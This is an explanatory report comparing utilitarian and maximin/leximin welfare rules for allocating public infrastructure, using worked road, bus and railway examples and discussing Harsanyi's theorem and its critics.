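# Utilitarian and Egalitarian Welfare in Allocating Public Infrastructure

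## The allocation problem and the two rules

Utilitarian welfare and egalitarian welfare are two ways of measuring how well a population fares, and each supplies a rule for spending public money. A government, transit agency or water authority can rarely afford everything that people in its area want, so it has to decide which places get a road, rail line, water main or clinic and which wait. The utilitarian rule is to add up the benefits to everyone and build whatever makes the total largest. The egalitarian rule is to build whatever does most for the person or group who will be worst off. Economists also call this rule maximin, or the Rawlsian rule after the philosopher John Rawls.

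The two rules often lead to investment in different places. Bullinger, Elkind and Köck (2026) observe in *Fair and Efficient Investment in Public Transportation* that maximising total welfare tends to favour areas of high demand and neglect thinly populated ones. Maximin directs the money to whoever has the worst service, however few they are.

### A planner, a budget and a list of projects

*Participatory Budgeting* (Aziz and Shah, 2020) gives a general model of the choice. In participatory budgeting, residents vote on how to spend part of a public budget, but a planner who knows what each resident would get from each project faces the same problem without a vote. The model has n residents, a list of projects with known costs, and a budget. An option is a set of projects, and it is feasible if their total cost is within the budget. Resident i's utility under option x, written uᵢ(x), is a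 number for how well off that person is in the respect being compared, such as travel time or access to jobs.

Aziz and Shah's example has 3,000 residents and a budget of $7 million. Projects A and B cost $3 million each, and C and D cost $2 million each. Two thousand residents like A and B equally and have no use for C or D. Five hundred want only C, and the other five hundred want only D. If the planner must fund each project completely or leave it out, two options stand out. One is to fund A and B, which gives the majority two projects they want and the other residents none. The other is to fund C, D and either A or B, which gives every resident one project they want.

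If the projects were divisible, the planner could also fund seven-tenths of each. Infrastructure can seldom be divided this way. *Infrastructure and Development* (Prud'homme, 2004) calls it lumpy and points out that a bridge eight-tenths built is useless. *The (Computational) Social Choice Take on Indivisible Participatory Budgeting* (Rey and Maly, 2023) covers only projects that are funded in full or not at all. Lumpiness can also leave money unspent. If the planner funds A and B, which together cost $6 million, the remaining $1 million is too little for either C or D.

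Infrastructure is also fixed in place. A factory can ship shoes to another town at little cost, but a sewer in one town does nothing for the next, and a planner who regrets leaving a district out cannot move the pipes there. Infrastructure can last for centuries, and Europeans still use some Roman roads and sewers. Prud'homme argues that because these investments are immobile and long-lived, they shape a country's economic geography for decades. Leaving a district out of this year's infrastructure spending is therefore more serious than leaving it out of a year's cash grants.

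Prud'homme's definition excludes clinics and hospitals, on the grounds that they depend more on staff than on structures and do not always last very long. The difference matters less for allocation, because a clinic, like infrastructure, mostly serves the people who can reach it.

The other complication is that people share what the planner builds. Bullinger and his co-authors model a transport network in which each traveller takes the quickest route between two points and the planner can speed up a limited number of links. In their example, two travellers start with journeys of length 10 and 13, and the budget is enough to cut one link's travel time to zero. The better choice is a link that neither traveller was using, because both then reroute over it and their journeys fall to 4 and 5. The more obvious choice, the longest link on a route already in use, brings both journeys down to 7.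 No share of the better link belongs to either traveller, and the planner could not have found it by looking for the slowest part of each person's current route.

### The two rules as formulas

A social welfare function is a formula that turns everyone's utilities into one ranking of the options. The general form is W(u₁(x), …, uₙ(x)), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* credits to the economists Abram Bergson and Paul Samuelson. The planner computes W for each feasible option and takes the highest. The two rules are two choices of W:

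- Utilitarian rule: choose the feasible x that maximises Σuᵢ(x), the sum of utilities.
- Maximin rule: choose the feasible x that maximises min uᵢ(x), the smallest utility anyone has.

Suppose, in the $7 million example, that a resident's utility is the number of funded projects they like. Funding A and B gives 2,000 people a utility of 2 and 1,000 people a utility of 0, so the sum is 4,000 and the minimum is 0. Funding A, C and D gives everyone a utility of 1, so the sum is 3,000 and the minimum is 1. The utilitarian rule therefore selects A and B, while maximin selects either A, C and D or B, C and D, which does equally well.

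The disagreement between the two rules depends on that supposition about utility. If A and B were two parks and the 2,000 residents would use only one of them, the second park would add no utility. The sum for A and B would drop to 2,000, and both rules would select the option that serves everyone.

Transport planners usually work with costs, such as minutes of travel. The utilitarian rule then minimises the sum of costs, and maximin minimises the largest cost anyone bears. In the network example, the better link lowers the total from 14 to 9 and the longest journey from 7 to 5, so it is better under both rules. The thesis *Exploring Welfare Maximization and Fairness in Participatory Budgeting* (2024) defines a voter's disutility as the budget minus the voter's utility, so minimising the largest disutility is the same as maximising the smallest utility.

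According to the thesis, guarantees for approximate solutions also do not carry over from one version to the other. For example, if the budget is 100 and the best attainable minimum utility is 2, the lowest attainable maximum disutility is 98. An option that leaves someone with nothing has a maximum disutility of 100, which is only about 2 per cent above the best, even though its minimum utility is 0.

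The number uᵢ can represent something other than happiness. In *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002) prefer the neutral term "evaluation" and allow the number to be an index of a person's opportunities or resources. Rawls applied his principle to primary goods, meaning basic liberties and other things any rational person would want, rather than to utilities. In transport, the usual choice is accessibility, the number of jobs, clinics or other destinations a person can reach within a given time or cost.

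### Leximin

Maximin ranks options only by their lowest utility, so it often produces ties. For example, if three villages have utilities (1, 2, 5) under one plan and (1, 3, 5) under another, maximin ranks the plans equally because the minimum is 1 in both. Yet the second village is better off under the second plan, and no village is worse off.

Leximin extends maximin by breaking such ties with the utility of the second worst-off, then the third, and so on. The planner sorts each plan's utilities from lowest to highest and compares the lists position by position until they differ. Here the lowest entries match and the next are 2 and 3, so the planner chooses (1, 3, 5). Two plans tie under leximin only if their sorted lists are identical.

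The difference between maximin and leximin matters in practice for roads and pipes. If one hamlet is so remote that no affordable project reaches it, the minimum is the same whatever the planner builds, and pure maximin gives no guidance on how to spend the budget. Leximin gives priority to the worst-off people whom the money can help.

### Comparing gains and comparing levels

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes two kinds of comparison between people. Level comparisons ask whether one person under one option is at least as well off as another person under another option. Unit comparisons ask how large one person's gain is relative to another's loss. The planner needs level comparisons to identify the worst-off under maximin, and unit comparisons to weigh gains against losses under the sum.

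The table compares two options, X and Y, for two people. With the planner's original figures, the sum rule selects X and maximin selects Y. The other rows record the figures on different scales.

| Utilities | Option X | Option Y | Larger sum | Higher minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | (0, 9) | (4, 4) | X, 9 to 8 | Y, 4 to 0 |
| Square root of every figure | (0, 3) | (2, 2) | Y, 4 to 3 | Y, 2 to 0 |
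| 10 added to the first person's figures | (10, 9) | (14, 4) | X, 19 to 18 | X, 9 to 4 |

Taking the square root of every welfare level preserves the order of the levels but changes the relative size of the gains, which here reverses the utilitarian ranking and leaves the maximin ranking unchanged. Adding 10 to one person's levels preserves every gain and loss but changes who is worse off, which here reverses only the maximin ranking. In general, the maximin ranking stays the same if the same increasing transformation is applied to everyone's levels. The utilitarian ranking stays the same if everyone's levels are multiplied by the same positive number, even if a different constant is then added for each person.

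The square-root row could describe a planner who thinks that the first bus a day matters more to a village than the tenth, and so records utilities that rise ever more slowly with service. As d'Aspremont and Gevers remark, the utilitarian formula is compatible with many attitudes to inequality, depending on how sharply each person's utility curve bends. A utilitarian planner who uses a sharply bending curve will spend a good deal on badly served places because service does more good there, even though the planner gives no weight to the gap between places itself.

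A planner who knows only how many minutes each project would save each person can apply the utilitarian rule, but would need the journey times themselves to apply maximin to them. Applying maximin to savings is easily confused with applying it to journey times, but the two can favour different projects. Suppose one village is 20 minutes from a hospital and another is 60. Road X cuts the longer trip to 50 minutes and leaves the other unchanged. Road Y takes 5 minutes off each, leaving trips of 15 and 55. Both roads save 10 minutes in total and leave 70 minutes of travel, so the utilitarian rule ranks them equally whether the planner counts minutes saved or minutes travelled. Maximin applied to journey times picks road X, because the worst trip is 50 minutes instead of 55. Maximin applied to savings picks road Y, because road X saves the nearer village nothing.

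Unlike happiness, minutes and kilometres have a common scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on social choice suggests that measures based on resources or on what people are able to do may allow comparisons between people with fewer moral problems than welfare based on satisfying preferences. Even so, a planner who treats a minute as equally important to a commuter and to a dialysis patient is making a judgement that measuring time cannot settle.

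### Pareto, anonymity and Pigou–Dalton

Social choice theorists judge rules like these by general principles, three of which come up often. This report explains what those three require, but omits the arguments that derive each rule from such principles.

Under the weak Pareto principle, an option is better if it makes everyone better off. Under the strong Pareto principle, it is better if it makes at least one person better off and no one worse off. The sum satisfies both, since a gain to one person raises it if no one else loses. Maximin satisfies only the weak form. It ranks (1, 2, 5) and (1, 3, 5) equal because the worst-off person gets 1 in each, although (1, 3, 5) is better under the strong form. Leximin satisfies both forms, which is a large part of its appeal over maximin.

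Anonymity requires that swapping the names attached to the utilities does not change the ranking, so (0, 9) and (9, 0) are equally good. All three rules satisfy it. A public body that follows it cannot give extra weight to a minister's constituency or to any other named region, whatever the reason. A planner who wants to favour poor districts has to reflect their poverty in the utilities, give more weight to lower utilities, or give up anonymity.

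The Pigou–Dalton transfer principle, named after the economists Arthur Pigou and Hugh Dalton, concerns transfers of a fixed amount of utility from a better-off person to a worse-off one that do not reverse their order. The weak version requires that such a transfer never make the allocation worse, and the strict version requires that it always make the allocation better. For example, moving one unit from the best-off person to the middle person changes (1, 2, 5) to (1, 3, 4). The sum stays at 8 and the minimum at 1, so the utilitarian rule and maximin each rank the two allocations equally. Both rules satisfy the weak version but fail the strict one. Leximin ranks (1, 3, 4) higher and satisfies both versions.

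Infrastructure decisions rarely transfer welfare so that one group gains exactly what another loses. Shifting a bus route from a suburb to a village may reduce the suburb's welfare by ten units and raise the village's by two. The Pigou–Dalton principle does not apply to such unequal trades, and these are the trades on which the two rules disagree.

### Maximin is not equality

The label "egalitarian" can mislead, because maximin does not aim at equal outcomes. A planner who cared only about equality would rank (1, 1) above (2, 5), and could reach (1, 1) by closing services until everyone had equally little. Philosophers call the complaint against this view the levelling-down objection. It does not apply to maximin or leximin as rankings, since both put (2, 5) above (1, 1), and d'Aspremont and Gevers note that cutting someone's utility when nobody else benefits never improves an allocation's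 ranking under either rule.

*Smart Transportation Without Neurons* (2026) describes a computer program that extends a metro network one segment at a time. It groups residents by indicators such as income and education, and defines a group's utility as the travel demand that the new line satisfies for that group. It treats utilitarian, Rawlsian and "equal sharing" objectives separately, where equal sharing seeks to equalise the added benefit across groups. The paper uses "egalitarian" to mean equal sharing, while Bullinger and his colleagues use it to mean maximin, so readers comparing the two need to check the formulas. If equal sharing were the only objective, a line that nobody used would satisfy it perfectly. Because it equalises only the added benefit, it can also leave existing gaps between groups unchanged.

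Maximin can widen a gap. A project that raises a village's welfare from 2 to 3 and a city's from 5 to 20 makes the two more unequal, but maximin ranks it above doing nothing because the village gains. Maximin never accepts a lower minimum in exchange for gains to others. It ranks (3, 4, 4) above (2, 50, 50), although the worst-off person gains only one unit and the other two lose 92 units in total. Leximin gives the same ranking. Critics of both rules, as d'Aspremont and Gevers report, object to this absolute priority for the smallest gain to the least advantaged over very large losses to everyone else.

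## How each rule chooses between dense and remote places

In a hypothetical region, people travel to one hospital from three places. A city has 9,000 people who live 20 minutes from the hospital, a suburb has 900 people at 50 minutes, and a village has 100 people at 90 minutes. The budget covers only one of three road projects, which cost the same. Project A would cut the city's journey to 17 minutes, project B the suburb's to 30, and project C the village's to 60.

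| Project | Who gains | Minutes saved per person | Person-minutes saved | Longest journey afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9,000 in the city | 3 | 27,000 | 90 |
| B | 900 in the suburb | 20 | 18,000 | 90 |
| C | 100 in the village | 30 | 3,000 | 60 |

A person-minute is one minute saved by one person, with one journey counted per person. The utilitarian rule selects A because it saves the most person-minutes, although each city resident saves only a tenth of what each villager would save under C. Maximin selects C because only C shortens the longest journey.

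Population affects the choice between projects under the sum but not under maximin. Under the sum, project C is worth 30 minutes multiplied by the number of villagers, so it beats A only if the village has more than 900 people. Under maximin, C would win even if only one person lived there. It would also win if the city had 9 million people and A saved them 27 million person-minutes, because the longest journey would still be 90 minutes under A and 60 under C.

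Maximin is insensitive to numbers because the longest journey in a population stays the same whether one person or a million people with equal or shorter journeys join it. *Fair Railway Network Design* (He, Botan and colleagues, 2024) models a country in which each inhabitant wants to travel between two cities. The sum weights each pair of cities in proportion to its travellers, whereas maximin gives a pair with one traveller the same weight as a pair with a million. The researchers computed the maximin networks but left them out of their main results, on the grounds that a rule that ignores population goes too far. Philosophers disagree about whether a fair rule may ignore numbers.

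Each rule can also favor a project that saves each person it helps very little time. A project that saved every city resident 21 seconds would beat C under the sum, with 3,150 person-minutes to C's 3,000. A project that cut the village's journey by one minute would rank above both A and B under maximin, though it would save only 100 person-minutes in total.

### Why the sum favours dense places

Under the utilitarian rule, a project's value is the number of users multiplied by their average gain. Bullinger and colleagues describe a tendency to favour high-demand areas, and the number of users is the most direct reason for it. Project A offers the smallest gain per person but reaches 90 times as many people as Project C.

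This advantage grows when a project costs much the same however many people use it, because the cost per user is then lower in dense places. In He and colleagues' model, the cost of a railway line depends on its length, not its number of passengers. If each of the three road projects costs £9 million, A costs £1,000 per person who benefits, B costs £10,000 and C costs £90,000. To match A's savings per pound, C would have to cost only £1 million. The advantage is smaller where land prices or tunnelling make each kilometre more expensive to build in the city.

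Running costs can follow the same pattern. *Designing Equitable Transit Networks* (Pavia, Martínez Mori and colleagues, 2022) studies a smaller city partly because transit systems in small cities lose significantly more money per trip than those in large ones. Water networks also have economies of scale.

Demand for travel between two places also tends to rise with the size of both. Transport modellers often represent this with a gravity model. In the version He and colleagues use, the number of people who want to travel between two cities is proportional to the product of their populations divided by the distance between them. Two cities of 9,000 people therefore generate 8,100 times as much travel as two villages of 100 the same distance apart, although each city has only 90 times as many people as a village. A planner who adds up time savings over all travellers will value links between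 large places far more than their populations alone would suggest.

The same product can enter through the planner's objective. *Integrating Equity Objectives in a Road Network Design Model* (Santos, Antunes and Miller, 2008) measures a town's accessibility by adding up the populations of the other towns, each divided by the cost of travelling there raised to some power. It then weights each town's accessibility by the town's own population and adds up the results, so each pair of towns contributes the product of its two populations divided by that power of the travel cost between them. The paper applies this objective to three artificial road networks, two with 10 towns and one with 20. In all three, the plan with the highest total connected the five largest towns by four-lane freeways, which left too little of the budget to do much for towns far from the large ones.

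A planner who counts trips with a gravity model also gives less weight to people in badly connected places. Distance or travel cost is in the denominator, so these people make fewer trips in the model. In the hospital example, suppose that each person's number of journeys is inversely proportional to journey time. City residents then make 4.5 times as many journeys each as villagers. If the planner multiplies the savings by the number of journeys, A is worth 40.5 times as much as C, up from 9 times. This calculation leaves out any new journeys that villagers would make on a faster road.

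Counting trips can also mislead a planner about who is able to travel. Martens (2011) argues in *Substance precedes methodology* that actual travel is a poor indicator of "potential mobility", a person's ability to travel given where they live and the time and money they have. Actual travel largely reflects people's phase of life and habits. Elderly people, for example, tend to travel less than people with jobs but are not necessarily less able to travel. Trip data are often the easiest to obtain, so a planner may unintentionally build such biases into the sum.

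### Ridership and the frequency of service

Density has another advantage for scheduled services, known as the Mohring effect. *New sources of economies and diseconomies of scale in on-demand ridepooling systems* (2021) explains that more passengers require more buses, which shorten waits for everyone on the route. On a congested road, by contrast, each additional driver slows the others down.

The effect follows from a model of waiting. If passengers arrive at random and f buses run per hour at regular intervals, the average wait is 1/(2f) hours, so one bus an hour means an average wait of 30 minutes and two mean 15. *Crowding controls the scaling of bus frequency with demand* (Patwardhan, Erkol and colleagues, 2026) considers an agency that divides a fixed number of bus-hours among its routes to minimise total waiting. At the best division, an extra bus-hour must save the same total waiting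 on every route, since otherwise the agency could reduce the total by moving buses. This gives Mohring's square-root rule, which makes each route's frequency proportional to √(d/t), where d is the number of passengers and t is the time a bus takes to complete the route.

Suppose the suburb and the village have bus routes that take equally long, and the agency can run eight buses an hour between them. The suburb's route has 900 passengers and the village's has 100, a ratio of 9 to 1. The square root of 9 is 3, so the rule gives the suburb three times as many buses as the village, which means six an hour for the suburb and two for the village.

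| Division of buses | Buses per hour (suburb, village) | Average wait in minutes (suburb, village) | Total waiting in person-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 4, 4 | 7.5, 7.5 | 7,500 |
| Square-root rule | 6, 2 | 5, 15 | 6,000 |
| In proportion to passengers | 7.2, 0.8 | 4.2, 37.5 | 7,500 |

The utilitarian rule selects the square-root division, and maximin selects the equal one, which makes the longest wait as short as possible. Under the square-root division, people in the suburb wait a third as long as people in the village, even though the agency runs only a third as many buses per passenger there. Density makes the service better and cheaper per head. But a utilitarian agency would not give the suburb buses in proportion to its passengers, because that division produces as much total waiting as the equal one.

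Crowding shifts the balance further towards busy routes. When buses fill up, some passengers wait for the next one, so extra buses on a crowded route save more time than the simple formula implies. In Patwardhan and colleagues' model, frequency on heavily crowded routes is proportional to d/t raised to the power 2/3 instead of 1/2. A route with nine times the passengers then gets about 4.3 times the buses. If the budget grows, frequency in the model rises disproportionately on the busier routes.

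Patwardhan and colleagues compared the model with about 3,000 bus routes in 19 metropolitan areas. They estimated the exponent for each area and found values between 0.50 and 0.67 in all but two, including 0.53 in Philadelphia, 0.62 in London and 0.67 in Toronto. Frequencies in these cities are therefore close to those that would minimise total waiting. Agencies may not have that aim, since they repeatedly adjust timetables for ridership, budgets, access and politics. Frequent service also attracts passengers, so part of the relationship may run in the other direction. The researchers excluded routes with 25 or fewer passengers or 12 or fewer buses a day, so the results have little bearing on the sparsest services, where the two rules differ most.

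High ridership also has drawbacks. An operator with many passengers may switch to larger buses, and people then spend longer at stops while others get on and off. *New sources of economies and diseconomies of scale* notes that extra doors can offset this. Another benefit of scale, it adds, is that an operator with more users can spend more on preventing accidents and disruptions.

### Larger gains where service is poor

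The utilitarian sum can also favor poorly served places, because an improvement there usually does more for each person. If the village has one bus an hour and the suburb has six, the waiting-time formula gives a reduction in the average wait from one more hourly bus of 15 minutes in the village and about 43 seconds in the suburb. With 100 passengers in the village and 900 in the suburb, the extra bus would save 1,500 person-minutes in the village and about 640 in the suburb, so the utilitarian rule favors the village.

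A project in a remote place wins under the sum if its larger gain per person outweighs the smaller number of people it reaches. Project C saves each villager 10 times as much time as A saves each city resident, but A reaches 90 times as many people, so C loses. The gain per person also cannot exceed the length of the existing journey, whereas the number of people who can live in a city has no comparable limit. Even a hospital in the village itself, which would eliminate the 90-minute journey, would save only 9,000 person-minutes, a third of what A saves.

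Time savings may also understate the difference in gains. He and colleagues suggest that people in a capital city already use trains often and may not change their behaviour to save a few minutes, whereas a new line could have a significant effect in a mid-sized city on the periphery. They give this as a reason to favour more egalitarian networks, but they do not test it, and their model keeps the number of travellers fixed. If a new line did attract many new passengers on the periphery, their benefits would raise its value under the utilitarian rule too.

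### Person, trip or area

To apply maximin, a planner has to decide who or what can count as worst off. According to the Victoria Transport Policy Institute's *Evaluating Transportation Equity* (2025), how analysts define and measure equity can significantly affect their results. Besides individuals, Santos and colleagues list households, regions, non-drivers, disabled people and income groups among the possible units.

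Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024) point out in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* that Rawls himself illustrated his principle with groups, using the average expectations of social classes and a "representative" member of the worst-off class. They observe that most other theories of distributive justice are about individuals.

Districts are convenient units because governments collect data by district, but averages can hide the people whom maximin is supposed to protect. Suppose the suburb and the village belong to one district. Its average journey to the hospital is 54 minutes, compared with 20 in the city, so the district is worst off. Project B would reduce its average to 36 minutes, whereas C would reduce it only to 51. Maximin applied to district averages therefore selects B and leaves the villagers 90 minutes from the hospital. The number of people who benefit matters within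 a district because an average, like a sum, gives each person equal weight. The choice of project can therefore depend on where district boundaries are drawn.

A transit planner may instead use the origin–destination pair, a start and an end point between which people want to travel. Pavia and colleagues' model of Chattanooga, Tennessee, has 46,008 such pairs. A pair has a utility of 1 if the transit route is as short as the shortest road route, and 0 if it is at least twice as long or does not exist. Utility falls linearly between these two extremes, so a transit route one and a half times as long has a utility of 0.5. Their utilitarian formula multiplies each pair's utility by its number of travellers, but their maximin formula leaves that number out, so a pair with one commuter can determine the whole result.

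The people who travel between the worst-connected pair of places are not necessarily the worst-off people. Someone with one terrible connection and several good ones would look badly off in an analysis of pairs but not in an analysis of their overall access. An analysis of pairs based on existing trips also omits people who have given up on a trip because no service exists.

People who live in the same place can have very different access. Martens recommends dividing the population by car ownership, and then by income, as a practical substitute for measuring each person's potential mobility. For instance, the 50-minute journey from the suburb might be the time by car, while a neighbour without a car needs two hours by bus. The worst-off person in the region would then live in the suburb, and a faster road to the village would not help that person.

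### Journey times or time saved

Maximin can favour different projects depending on whether the planner applies it to journey times or to savings, as the earlier example of two villages and two roads showed. Santos and colleagues call a concern with the resulting levels "absolute" and a concern with gains "relative". They adopt the absolute version because they want road improvements to distribute accessibility itself equitably.

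The ranking in the hospital example changes if the planner applies maximin to time savings. Projects A, B and C then rank equally, because each leaves some people with no saving. A new junction outside the hospital that took one minute off everyone's journey would rank above all three, even though the longest journey would still be 89 minutes.

Leximin, which breaks ties by looking at the next worst-off, produces an odder result when the planner applies it to savings. Project A leaves 1,000 people without a saving, B leaves 9,100 and C leaves 9,900. If the unit is the person, leximin selects A because it leaves the fewest people without a saving. An egalitarian rule applied to gains thus favours the city, as the utilitarian rule does, because most people live there. If the unit is the place, each project helps one of the three places, and leximin selects C because its one positive saving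 is the largest.

Martens distinguishes between giving every group an equal share of a project's benefits and reducing existing gaps between groups. He regards the choice as political, but notes that a planner who asks only for equal shares treats the situation before the project as fair. That assumption is hard to defend in the hospital example, since the villagers start with a journey 70 minutes longer than the city's. A planner might still have reason to look at gains, for example to check that each place gets something in return if all three contribute equally to the cost. That would assess the fairness of the project, whereas maximin in its usual form applies to the position people are left in.

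### When maximin cannot choose

Suppose a survey finds unstable ground on the road to the village, making project C unaffordable. The longest journey is then 90 minutes whatever the planner does. Maximin therefore ranks A, B and doing nothing equally, although A would save 27,000 person-minutes and make nobody worse off.

Large networks make this failure more likely, because a single pair of places without service is enough to cause it. In the Chattanooga model, maximin ranks all networks that leave at least one pair without a usable connection equally, whether they serve many pairs, few or none. Pavia and colleagues report that the average utility of the maximin solution is zero at every budget too small to serve all 46,008 pairs, while the utilitarian solution's average is positive at those budgets. They begin their comparison of the two rules at the smallest budget with which maximin can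 give every pair some service.

Ties can also occur when the budget does help people. In an example by He and colleagues, a large city X is 2 units from each of two smaller cities, Y and Z, which are 1 unit apart. Sixteen people want to travel between X and Y, sixteen between X and Z, and five between Y and Z. The planner can afford two of the three possible railway lines, and people can take a bus where there is no line.

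If buses take five times as long as trains, the two rules disagree. When both lines run from X, people travelling between Y and Z must go through X, which takes 4 units of time. Total travel time is 84. If the planner instead connects Y and Z directly and builds one line to X, the longest journey is 3 and the total is 85. The utilitarian rule selects the first network, and maximin selects the second. If buses take only three times as long as trains, people travelling between Y and Z in the first network take the bus, which takes 3 units. The longest journey is then 3 in both networks, so maximin ranks them equally. The total is 79 in the first and still 85 in the second.

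### What leximin repairs

Both *Leximax Approximations and Representative Cohort Selection* (2022) and *Operational Research* (2023), a survey of methods in that field, note that maximin can overlook disadvantaged people other than the very worst-off. Both use "leximax" for what is usually called leximin.

When project C is unaffordable, leximin breaks the tie between A and B in favour of B. The village's journey takes 90 minutes under either project, so leximin compares the suburb's journey, which takes 30 minutes under B and 50 under A. If the budget covered two projects, maximin would select C but rank A and B equally for the second, because the village's 60 minutes would remain the longest journey with either one, while leximin would select C and B.

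Pavia and colleagues note that a planner can also break ties by adding a small multiple of total utility to the maximin formula, so that the total decides between options with the same minimum. This method selects A when C is unaffordable, and A and C when there is money for two projects. This method and leximin both prevent the planner from wasting the budget, but they send the money to different places. A planner who adopts maximin out of concern for badly served places would probably prefer leximin, while one who sees the minimum as a safeguard and otherwise wants the greatest total benefit has more reason to use the sum.

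Leximin also counts improvements that reach only some of the worst-off people, because its sorted list keeps repeated values. In an example from *Reducing Leximin Fairness to Utilitarian Optimization* (2024), the utilities (1, 4, 7, 1) are sorted into (1, 1, 4, 7). Raising one of the two 1s increases the second entry, so leximin ranks the result higher even though the minimum is still 1. Similarly, a cheaper version of C that reached only half the village would leave 50 people at 90 minutes. Maximin would not count this as an improvement, but leximin would rank it above A and B.

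Leximin takes some account of numbers, since it prefers having 50 people at the worst level to having 100, but it never weighs those numbers against gains to people who are better off. It would rank a project that shortened one villager's journey from 90 minutes to 89 and helped nobody else above A and B, even though the project would save only one person-minute. Small differences in measured journey times can also determine the ranking. If the suburb were 89 minutes from the hospital, leximin would rank a one-minute saving for the 100 villagers above a project that saved all 900 suburban residents an hour. Few travel-time surveys are accurate enough to justify relying so heavily on a one-minute difference.

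Leximin can also leave the average traveller worse off. Pavia and colleagues compute it in rounds. In each round they find the network that does most for the worst-served pair, require all later networks to serve that pair at least as well, and then remove it from the objective. With 80 per cent of the budget needed to give every pair its shortest route, they found that raising the minimum in successive rounds could lower average utility across all pairs. After a few rounds, overall utility hardly changed. The average among the remaining pairs kept rising, partly because removing the worst-served pair raises that average even if the network stays the same.

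Leximin also requires a choice of unit. In the railway example with the faster buses, if the unit is the person, leximin selects the network with both lines from X, as the utilitarian rule does, because 5 people have a journey of 3 units in that network, compared with 16 in the network with a direct line between Y and Z. If the unit is the pair of cities, leximin selects the network with the direct line, because its journeys from longest to shortest are 3, 2 and 1, compared with 3, 2 and 2 in the other network.

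## The case for each rule in social choice theory

Social choice theorists, who study ways of combining many people's preferences or welfare into one ranking, have defended both the utilitarian and the egalitarian rule. They have done so partly with thought experiments about fair choice and partly with theorems that derive a rule from general principles.

### The equal-chance argument for the sum

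In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), the economist John Harsanyi imagines someone choosing between two social systems without knowing what position they would have in either. The person assumes an equal chance, 1/n, of taking the place of each of the n members of society. Harsanyi holds that a rational person facing risk maximises expected utility, which means multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. The value of option x to this person is therefore

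(1/n)u₁(x) + … + (1/n)uₙ(x) = (1/n)Σuᵢ(x),

which is average utility. As long as the population is the same under every option, the highest average and the largest sum belong to the same option. Harsanyi regards a preference formed in this way as a moral judgement, because someone who might turn out to be anyone cannot favour their own interests. William Vickrey had put forward the same idea in 1945, according to Arrow (1973), in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*.

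In the hospital example, the person behind the veil has a 90 per cent chance of living in the city, 9 per cent in the suburb and 1 per cent in the village. The expected journey is 23.4 minutes if the planner builds nothing, 20.7 with project A, 21.6 with B and 23.1 with C. Someone who wants the shortest expected journey chooses A, the city's road. These figures weight every minute equally, whereas Harsanyi's argument uses utilities. Someone who dreaded a 90-minute journey to hospital could care about the village far more than a 1 per cent chance of living there suggests.

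### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi's other argument needs no veil. He published it in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), and the philosopher Hilary Greaves restates it in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. The theorem concerns lotteries, which assign probabilities to outcomes. An agency that commits to a tunnel before it knows the condition of the rock is choosing a lottery in this sense. There are three premises:

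- For each person, the ranking of lotteries from better to worse obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
- The overall ranking, which orders lotteries by how good they are for society, obeys the same axioms.
- If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

Economists call the last premise ex ante Pareto because it compares people's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. By the theorem, with a suitable scale for each person's utility, the overall value of a lottery p is ΣᵢΣₓp(x)uᵢ(x), so society should rank lotteries by the sum of everyone's expected utilities.

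The sum emerges from the way expected utility treats mixtures. Write Uᵢ(p) for person i's expected utility under lottery p and V(p) for society's. By the Pareto premise, two lotteries that are equally good for everyone are equally good overall, so V depends only on the individual figures: V(p) = F(U₁(p), …, Uₙ(p)). Now toss a coin to decide between lotteries p and q. Each person's expected utility from the toss is halfway between their figures for p and q, and society's must be halfway too. If a and b are the two lists of individual figures, then

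F(½a + ½b) = ½F(a) + ½F(b),

and the same holds for any other probabilities. A function with this property is a weighted sum plus a constant, F(a) = c + Σwᵢaᵢ. The constant does not affect the ranking, and changing the scale of each person's utility absorbs the weights.

Suppose an agency can build one clinic, in either the town of East or the town of West. Building in East gives the two towns utilities of (1, 0), and West gives (0, 1). An agency that ranked lotteries by the lower of the two towns' expected utilities would value each site at 0 but a coin toss between them at ½. Expected utility theory rules out that ranking, because a lottery between two equally good options cannot be better than either. If the agency instead adds the towns' expected utilities, East, West and the coin toss are all worth 1.

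### Objections to the premises

The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the coin toss can be better because it gives each town a chance, whereas a decision to build in East gives West none. Greaves counts Diamond among the critics who question whether an overall ranking has to obey expected utility theory, even if an individual's ranking should.

A defender of Harsanyi can reply that the losing town is equally far from a clinic whether a coin toss or a decree decided the site. The defender can also count the procedure as part of the outcome. In Greaves's statement of the theorem, an outcome includes everything that matters to anyone's well-being, so "East gets the clinic after a fair draw" and "East gets the clinic by decree" can be different outcomes with different utilities. The theorem still holds, but the agency then has to put a value on fair treatment, which travel surveys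 don't measure.

The Pareto premise has critics too. Suppose one plan gives both towns a utility of 4 for certain, while under another a coin toss decides which town gets 10 and which gets 0. Each town expects 5 from the gamble, so ex ante Pareto ranks it higher, although it is certain to leave one town with nothing. Greaves acknowledges that someone who thinks equality is valuable in itself has a principled reason to reject the premise. She also reports an argument by Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that people are sovereign over their tastes but their factual beliefs deserve less deference. If every resident prefers a riverside route because they all underestimate the risk of flooding, their agreement is a poor reason to build there.

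There is still a case for adding up people's welfare if we reject expected utility theory. *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) extends Harsanyi's result without assuming the theory for either society or individuals. It uses two weak dominance conditions instead, one across risky states of the world and one across people.

### Whether the theorem's utilities measure welfare

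Amartya Sen and John Weymark accept, at least for the sake of argument, that Harsanyi derived a sum, but deny that it is a sum of welfare. The utilities in the theorem are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which an analyst works out from a person's ranking of gambles.

Suppose everyone in two equally large suburbs is indifferent between a certain 30-minute journey and a coin toss between 10 minutes and 40. On the von Neumann–Morgenstern scale, 30 minutes is then halfway between the other two, so a road that cuts one suburb's journey from 40 minutes to 30 is worth as much as a road that cuts the other's from 30 to 10. Sen and Weymark would question this, because the 20-minute saving may do people twice as much good, and the two savings may be equal on the scale only because people dislike gambling with their time.

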